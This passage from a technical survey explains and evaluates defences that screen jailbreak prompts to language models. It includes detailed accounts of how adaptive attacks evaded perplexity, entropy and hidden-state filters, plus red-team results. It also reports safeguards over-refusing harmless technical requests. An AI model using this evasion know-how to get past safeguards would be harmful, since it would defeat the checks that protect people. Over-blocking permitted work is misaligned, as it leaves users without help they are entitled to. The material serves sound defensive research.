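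Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by also measuring the number of tokens in the prompt. A GCG attack appends a long suffix to a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on perplexity and token count. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set and, judging by its scores, raised only about one false alarm.

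The classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set. Such prompts use ordinary sentences, so neither their perplexity nor their length distinguishes them from harmless prompts. The good result on machine-generated attacks depends on the attacker using the published GCG code unchanged. Because the classifier still measures the perplexity of the whole prompt, an attacker could probably evade it by adding ordinary text.

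### Windows and the first adaptive attacks

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that scores the whole prompt and one that splits it into windows of ten tokens. They computed perplexity with the defended model itself (self-perplexity) and set each threshold at the highest value found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without adversarial suffixes. On four of the five models, the filters caught every GCG attack that was not designed to evade them. On the fifth, the whole-prompt filter missed 1% of these attacks.

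This threshold comes from harmful requests rather than a quantile of harmless traffic, so it does not control the false-positive rate. Jain and colleagues measured false positives on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The whole-prompt filter rejected 6.3% of them on average, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16.2% on Guanaco, so the same rule for setting the threshold gave very different false-positive rates on different models.

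Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to drop about one harmless prompt in ten. They suggested applying another defence to high-perplexity prompts, such as paraphrasing them, instead of rejecting them.

They also tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the filter and used perplexity as the evasion term in the weighted sum to be minimised. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, the attack's prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the suffix was hardly more effective than the harmful request alone, and larger weights made it useless.

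Shorter suffixes worked better. The table shows results for the same weight of 0.1 and windows of ten tokens. The last column gives the estimated joint success rate if fooling the model and passing the filter are independent.

| Suffix length | Success against the model | Share that pass the filter | Estimated joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
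| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

The ten-token suffix has an advantage over the longer one partly because ordinary text can dilute it within a window. A run of 20 unusual tokens always fills at least one window of ten, but a run of ten usually straddles two. With the surprisals from the earlier example, a window that is half suffix and half ordinary text has a perplexity of about 245 instead of 3,000. A defender could use overlapping windows, but then more harmless stretches of text might cross the threshold.

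These results looked much better for the defender than the image detectors' results. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to text being hard to optimise, since an attacker can only swap whole tokens, and warned that better search methods could remove this advantage. As with the first attack on the dropout detector, the failure might have been due to a weak attack rather than a strong filter.

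### A fluency limit from pairs of tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues later found attacks that could pass such filters. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025), they proposed limiting how unnatural a prompt may be, much as image researchers limit distortion, so that researchers could compare attacks under the same rule.

An N-gram is a sequence of $N$ tokens, and their limit uses pairs, called bigrams. They counted the pairs in a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and other text. If $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs, the estimated probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

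$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

They added one to the count of every pair so that a pair missing from the data would not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is then

$$\mathrm{PPL}_2=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

The filter slides a window along the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from natural text would pass. In their check on Alpaca, a set of instructions averaging 30 tokens, 99.9% of whole prompts also passed. Longer prompts contain more windows, so their false-positive rate may be higher.

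Very strange text can still pass the filter. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and a rare one 1 in a million. A window of seven pairs, four of them rare, has a perplexity of about 19,000 and passes. A window crosses the threshold only if at least five of its seven pairs are rare.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models using 300 harmful requests. Besides GCG, they used PRS, which places the request in a prepared template and improves a suffix by random search. The other three, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR, are designed to produce more natural text. The table gives average success rates, with the adaptive attacks in the last column.

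| Attack | No filter | Filter, unaware attack | Filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

(The 1% for GCG comes from the results for the ten models. The printed average is 9%, which appears to be their sum.)

A test without adaptive attacks would have suggested that the filter completely stops PRS, the strongest attack. After PRS was adapted to the filter, its success rate fell by only 7 percentage points on average, and it still succeeded far more often than the attacks designed to write natural text. The loss varied between models, with success falling from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B but only from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B.

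PRS changes tokens at random and keeps a change if it makes the desired reply more likely. The adapted version also requires the new prompt to pass the filter, and it draws its changes from the 100,000 most likely bigrams. If the starting text does not pass, the attacker first alters the offending parts until it does. This avoids the weighted sum that Jain and colleagues used, a type of objective that Bryniarski and colleagues found wasteful. On Llama-2-7B, the median bigram perplexity of the suffixes fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit.

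Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to the older self-perplexity filters, whose thresholds were set to pass 99.9% of harmless prompts. For this comparison, they used 50 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B and measured the attacker's computation in arithmetic operations.

| Filter | Attack success | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $3.4\times10^{16}$ |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | $5.2\times10^{16}$ |
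| Windowed self-perplexity | 62% | $2.3\times10^{17}$ |

The prompts that evaded the windowed self-perplexity filter also passed the whole-prompt version. The self-perplexity filter and the bigram limit reduced the attack's success by the same amount, but the attack needed about seven times as much compute against self-perplexity as it did with no filter, compared with one and a half times as much against the bigram limit. The attacker has to run the language model to check a candidate's self-perplexity, whereas a bigram check takes only a table lookup.

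Jain and colleagues argued that the computation text attacks require is a useful obstacle, but Boreiko and colleagues think this obstacle gives a false sense of security. The absolute figures support the second view. On a processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second, the three attacks would take about 6, 9 and 39 minutes, which would hardly deter a determined attacker. The computing time would matter more to an attacker who needed a new suffix for each of thousands of requests.

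A stricter threshold gives more protection. When Boreiko and colleagues set the bigram threshold to pass only 95% of natural text, PRS had trouble exceeding 25% success on Llama-2-7B. But that threshold would wrongly flag about 5% of natural text, close to the false-positive rate that Jain and colleagues found too high.

Even the lenient threshold blocks many non-English prompts. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 harmful requests without adding any attack and measured how many the filter rejected.

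| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | German | 29.0% |
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Chinese, Korean | 0.0% |

The filter scores only how common the pairs of tokens are, so harmless Finnish prompts would probably fare about the same as the harmful requests. The bigram counts come from an officially English-only collection. A defender who serves several languages would need separate counts and thresholds for each.

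### Accumulating a rise in entropy

Some newer attacks produce suffixes that are fluent enough to avoid a high perplexity in any one window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, look for a smaller change that lasts for many tokens. They measure entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

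$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\ln p(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Surprisal depends on which token actually comes next, but entropy depends only on the probabilities before it. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.7 nats, and an even choice among 100 has 4.6.

The baseline comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. The defender computes the entropy at each of its tokens and takes the median, $\hat\mu_0$. The spread $\hat\sigma_0$ is 1.4826 times the median absolute distance from $\hat\mu_0$, a factor that makes it match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline. For each token of the user's message, the detector then computes

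$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0},\qquad W_t=\max\{0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k\},\qquad W_0=0,$$

and raises the alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. This running total is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The constant $k$ sets how large a rise in entropy must be before it adds to the total, and the main experiments use $k=0$.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues illustrate the test on Llama-2-7B with $h=43.9$. If one unusual word in a harmless prompt has a standardised entropy of 10 and the following tokens average −0.5, the total rises to 10 and returns to zero 20 tokens later. If a suffix instead keeps the standardised entropy at 2, the total reaches 44 after 22 tokens and triggers the alarm, although no single token is very unusual. The last position where the total was zero is an estimate of where the suffix begins.

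Long harmless prompts may be a problem when $k=0$, because nothing pulls the total down if entropy stays near its baseline. If the standardised values were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, random variation alone would bring the total to 43.9 after about 1,900 tokens on average. This is a rough estimate, because real tokens are not independent. Raising $k$ to 0.5 would reduce this drift, but it made the detector less accurate on all six models tested.

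### Harmless prompts matched in perplexity

The main test used 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 attacks from five methods, including GCG and several that aim for fluent text. To keep perplexity from revealing which prompts were attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues divided the perplexity values of three fluent attacks into 70 narrow ranges and selected harmless prompts with the same distribution. Half of the harmless prompts came from a collection of questions in many languages and half from a collection of instructions. Whole-prompt perplexity did no better than chance on this set, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51.

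The table compares the sequential test with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision.

| Model | F1, windowed | F1, sequential | AUROC, windowed | AUROC, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
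| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

On a balanced set, a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 of 0.67, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The sequential test is clearly better on three models and slightly better on the other three.

Most of the improvement comes from accumulating the signal. On Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 with entropy by using the cumulative sum instead of scoring single tokens. The same change raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87 with surprisal. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

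On a separate set of 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, the sequential test caught 84% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 29%, and the windowed filter caught 82% at 37%. Both false-positive rates are far too high for a detector that rejects prompts by itself. The sequential test also did better than the windowed filter when Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the attacks. With new thresholds, it caught 84% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 18%, while the windowed filter flagged 99% of harmless prompts.

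They also suggest using the test to decide which prompts to send to a slower, trained safety classifier. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks, this cut calls to the classifier by 34% to 42%, depending on the classifier's version. The share of attacks caught fell by two or three percentage points.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the thresholds in their main test using examples of the same attack methods that the detector later faced. When they set the threshold without one method and then tested on that method, the sequential test lost its advantage at $k=0$. Its average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. These scores are lower partly because each test set had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts, but the comparison between the two detectors is still fair.

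### The missing adaptive test

No attacker in these experiments tried to evade the sequential test. The attackers designed some suffixes to have low perplexity and some GCG suffixes to fool the safety classifier, but they never took the accumulated entropy into account. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker could look for suffixes that keep the rise in entropy small.

Results from other defences for language models suggest that detection rates would be lower against an adaptive attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks.

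An attacker could start with the method that defeated the bigram limit, computing $W_t$ for each candidate suffix and keeping only changes that leave it below the threshold. At $h=43.9$, a 20-token suffix could average 2.1 spreads above the baseline without causing an alarm if the total was zero when the suffix began. An attacker who did not know the system prompt would have to estimate the baseline, perhaps from published system prompts, and leave a larger margin. Only an experiment could show how often such a suffix would still make the model comply.

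## Classifiers and hidden-state scores that screen prompts

Perplexity and entropy measure how predictable a prompt's text is, so a jailbreak in ordinary sentences can pass both tests. Alon and Kamfonas's filter missed every handwritten jailbreak in its test set. Other filters try to score what a prompt means. Some use a separate classifier trained on harmless and hostile prompts. Others use the guarded model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

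### Training a classifier on harmless and hostile prompts

Developers usually take an existing language model and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on prompts labelled harmless or hostile. For a new prompt, the classifier produces a logit $z(x)$, and the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}},$$

so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. Rejecting everything above 0.5 would make sense only if live traffic resembled the training data and both kinds of mistake mattered equally. Defenders therefore set the threshold from the scores of harmless prompts.

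Measured false-positive rates are lowest when the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes this point about PromptSentinel-X, a classifier with a reported false-positive rate of 0.5%. Its test set had 465 prompts, so that rate means at most two false alarms.

NotInject, a harder test, contains 339 harmless prompts with words that are common in attacks. Munirathinam added a detector that matches prompts against known attacks while allowing for synonyms. The detector raised the number of false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13, but caused none on the 56 harmless prompts in another test set.

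In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked four prompt-injection filters with access to each filter's score. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against the fourth. They still consider such filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, because a filter is easy to add and leaves the model unchanged.

### Scores from the guarded model's hidden states

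A language model has to compute hidden states anyway, so a filter that uses them adds little cost. Zhang and colleagues tested several such filters. HiddenDetect compares the hidden state $h_\ell$ at the prompt's last token with a refusal vector $r$, a direction that the developers associate with replies such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". The score at layer $\ell$ is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(h_\ell,r)=\frac{h_\ell^{\top}r}{\|h_\ell\|_2\,\|r\|_2},$$

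which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With two numbers instead of thousands, a hidden state of (3, 4) and a refusal vector of (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. High values are suspicious.

HSF combines the two approaches by training a small classifier on the hidden states of the last few tokens. SaP learns a set of flat boundaries that enclose the hidden states of safe prompts at one layer. Its score is

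$$\max_j\big(\phi_j^{\top}h-\xi_j\big),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the direction of boundary $j$ and $\xi_j$ its position. The score is positive if the hidden state lies outside any boundary, and SaP's developers use zero as the threshold.

To compare the detectors fairly, Zhang and colleagues reset each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on the same 200 harmless prompts. They then used full access to the model and the detector to attack these three detectors and the gradient-based GradSafe, and detection rates fell to between 0% and 28%.

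### Following a prompt's neighbours from layer to layer

Zhang and colleagues suspected that detectors fail because they examine only one layer or a few. Their detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), tracks a prompt's hidden state through every layer. Because a jailbreak combines a harmful request with text that gets the model to comply, they expected its hidden state to resemble those of harmful prompts at some layers and those of harmless prompts at others. They expected a harmless prompt to stay near other harmless prompts at every layer.

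The defender first collects a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and stores the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer. When a new prompt arrives, MTK sorts the 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by their distance from it. It then finds the ten nearest harmless ones and averages their positions in the sorted list:

$$r_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathrm{position}_\ell(b_j),$$

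where $b_j$ is the $j$-th nearest harmless prompt at layer $\ell$. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, they occupy positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten occupy positions 41 to 50 and the average is 45.5.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each prompt has 32 averages. A harmless prompt's averages might stay near 5.5, while a jailbreak's might start at 9, rise to 45 in the middle layers and fall to 6. The positions depend only on which reference prompts are nearer, so doubling every distance would not change them.

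The last step is an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. It splits the lists at random values until each list is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual lists. Zhang and colleagues fit the forest only to harmless prompts and set the threshold at the quantile that gives the desired false-positive rate.

MTK had an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95 over ten kinds of unaware attack on each of four models. It had the best result of eight detectors in 31 of 40 comparisons. But the detection rate depends heavily on how many false alarms the defender accepts. The table gives the rates for unaware GCG attacks.

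| False-positive rate | HSF | HiddenDetect | MTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 3% | 19% |
| 1% | 19% | 52% | 74% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% | 43% | 88% | 95% |

A service that rejected 5% of harmless prompts would annoy many of its users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, MTK is still the best of the three but misses four out of five attacks.

Performance also depends on the size and sources of the reference bank. Cutting the bank from 800 prompts of each kind to 200 lowered average AUROC over three attacks from 0.94 to 0.84. When each half of the bank came from a single collection, AUROC ranged from about 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the collections. The bank size and anomaly detector the developers chose were the best of those they tried on these same attacks, so a new user might get somewhat worse results.

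Zhang and colleagues report that MTK detects 85% of adaptive attacks. On Llama-2-7B, this is an average over three full-knowledge attacks, each run with nine weights on evasion. In seven of the 27 settings, the model complied with at most 5% of the attacks, and MTK caught all the attacks. These attacks pose little danger even without a detector, and leaving out those seven settings lowers the average to 80%. In the setting that worked best for the attacker, MTK caught 75% of attacks, and 19% both evaded MTK and got the model to comply. For one attack on Vicuna-7B, these figures were 85% and 13%.

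The samples may also have been very small. For one of the three attacks, all nine detection rates match a whole number of prompts out of 21, which would be very unlikely if each test had used hundreds. With 21 prompts, a measured rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate between about 53% and 92%.

Even so, MTK did far better than the four other detectors in the same study. No one seems to have tested it independently yet. A test would be especially useful because MTK relies on positions in a sorted list, which change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient. Several image defences seemed strong for the same reason until Athalye and colleagues attacked them properly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak's hidden states close to harmless ones at every layer.

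### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting, can sharply raise a filter's false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, using the thresholds they had set on ordinary instructions. They also tried adding OR-Bench prompts, labelled as harmless, to each competing filter's training data.

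| Detector | Attacks caught | False positives, ordinary prompts | False positives, alarming words | Attacks caught after retraining | False positives, alarming words, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |

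SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge each prompt, caught nearly every attack but also rejected more than half of these harmless prompts. After retraining, it still rejected one in four. SaP had few false alarms before retraining. Retraining removed some of them but also made SaP miss almost half of the attacks it had previously caught.

If such prompts are rare, the overall false-positive rate can stay low even though nurses, chemistry students and security engineers may find the service nearly useless for their work.

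MTK's 2% is impressive, but a quarter of the harmless prompts in its reference bank come from OR-Bench, so it is fairer to compare MTK with the retrained detectors. Zhang and colleagues write that their reference and test prompts come from different datasets, but OR-Bench supplies harmless prompts for both, and AdvBench supplies harmful requests for both. The individual prompts may differ, but having prompts of the same style in the reference bank gives MTK an advantage. On models that also take images, its false-positive rate on similar harmless inputs was 1.4% for one model and 7.3% for another, while six rivals had rates between 11.5% and 44.5%.

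### Constitutional Classifiers

A company that runs a chatbot for millions of people needs a false-positive rate much lower than 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to reach one with filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work for nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need help with many steps to build a weapon.

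The training data come from a constitution, a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as buying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and replies for each entry. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak methods. The permitted entries give the classifier harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and Sharma and colleagues added more permitted entries to reduce false alarms.

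One classifier scores the prompt before the model replies. A second scores the reply as the model writes it, estimating after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the reply stops. A later, lower estimate cannot undo the stop, so by the end of training the score after token $t$ is the highest estimate so far:

$$p_t=\max_{k\le t}\sigma(z_k),$$

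where $z_k$ is the logit after token $k$ and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. If the estimates after four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, and a threshold of 0.6 stops the reply at the third token.

Because either classifier can block a conversation, their false alarms add up, so Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds together. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the false-alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and could total at most 5% for single prompts. On OR-Bench, the filters could add at most 5 percentage points. The OR-Bench limit directly restricts false alarms caused by alarming words, which the usual calibration on ordinary prompts does not do.

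Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and told the participants how the system was built. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. No reported jailbreak drew answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In a sample of prompts from this exercise, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

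However, the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal increase represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

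The red-team result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had yet attacked that version by hand. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

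### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the reply together with the prompt, because some harmful replies look harmless without the prompt. This exchange classifier was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run than the two it replaced.

They reduced the computation needed by screening exchanges in two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not block the user, so the first threshold can be low enough to catch almost every attack.

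The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's hidden states from all its layers. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or about 21,000 times as many.

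A probe that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, so in training Cunningham and colleagues average its logits over 16 consecutive tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\big),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the hidden states at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If one token has a logit of 20 and the other 15 have −4, the average is −2.5 and the probability of harm is only 8%. If all 16 have a logit of 3, the probability is 95%. In use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens replaces the fixed window, because it takes less memory.

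Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those opening tokens as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to $\exp(\bar z_t)$. A token with an average logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange increases the loss heavily.

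If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the final logit is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A logit of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier give a combined score of −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. Adding the classifier helps because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers did.

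Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

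| Design | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

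The evidence suggests that the final system is more robust than the old one, but few vulnerabilities were found. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of yielding one or none. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

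These results are much better than those of the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, but the attackers here had less access. They could query the system and see whether it blocked a prompt, while Nasr and colleagues could also use the filter's score to guide their search. The attackers' goals also differed, since a universal jailbreak must work on many questions and produce detailed answers.

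In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 attacks among them, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals, at least 400 of them false alarms. A false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

### What happens to a blocked request

In 2026 a blocked request often goes to another model instead of being refused. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and when one fires, the user usually sees the request switch to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the replacement, Opus 5, is capable in general but can give a malicious user less help with biology. A false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of no answer, so the company can set a stricter threshold.

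Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have their own filters. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrow set of higher-risk requests that either go to a less capable model or get no answer. Anthropic is trying to reduce false alarms by retraining the classifiers and considering how much it trusts the account. When a classifier blocks a request from a developer's software to Fable 5, the developer receives a refusal notice with the classifier's category. Developers can have the request retried automatically on Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

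The filters on Fable 5 may fire more often than the 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5, but the evidence is weak. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a second-hand press account, reports that the filters fire in under 5% of sessions. This figure is an upper limit, and it isn't directly comparable to the Sonnet figure because a session can contain many requests. Suppose each session had 20 requests, all equally likely to trigger the filters. If the filters fired in close to 5% of sessions, they would affect about 0.26% of requests, five times the Sonnet figure. If they fired in 1% of sessions, the two rates would be about the same. Fable 5's filters also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers.

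Technical users probably have far more prompts blocked than the average user. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The drop is so large that the test probably counted blocked questions as wrong. If so, and if the blocked questions were no harder than the others, the filters blocked about 40% of these harmless exam questions.

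On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall, which implies that the filters diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

Developers have also complained that Fable 5 blocked or diverted routine work when their files contained terms such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook", the trade site it-daily reports in *False Positives*. In the programming language Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that appears in many harmless programs. These individual reports don't show how often routine work is blocked or diverted, but Anthropic acknowledges that its filters still block legitimate requests and says it is working to make them more precise.

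## Whether detection can be easier than correct classification

Detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though detection looks easier. A detector only has to notice the alteration and can then refuse to answer, while a robust classifier has to give the image its correct label. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change up to some size can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes half as large, although that classifier may take impossibly long to run.

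### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one function that returns either a label or a rejection. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest distortion the attacker may use. The function is robust on a clean image $x$ with true label $y$ if it returns $y$ for $x$ and, for every other image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, returns $y$ or rejects. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

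The new classifier must always give a label. It runs the detector on its input image $\hat x$ and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The proof that the new classifier still returns $y$ has three steps.

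1. The clean image $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and the detector accepts it. The search therefore always has at least one image to find.
2. Let $x'$ be the accepted image whose label the classifier returns. It lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, so by the triangle inequality
$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .$$
3. The detector is robust on $x$ up to $\epsilon$, so every image it accepts within that distance has the label $y$.

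An image with a single pixel shows why the distance halves. Suppose the pixel's clean value is 0.50, the correct label is cat, and $\epsilon$ is 0.08. The detector accepts values up to 0.53 as cats, rejects those between 0.53 and 0.60, and accepts values from 0.60 as dogs. If the attacker moves the pixel to 0.54, the search covers 0.50 to 0.58, where the only accepted values are cats. If the attacker moves it by 0.06, more than half of $\epsilon$, to 0.56, the search covers 0.52 to 0.60 and could return either label.

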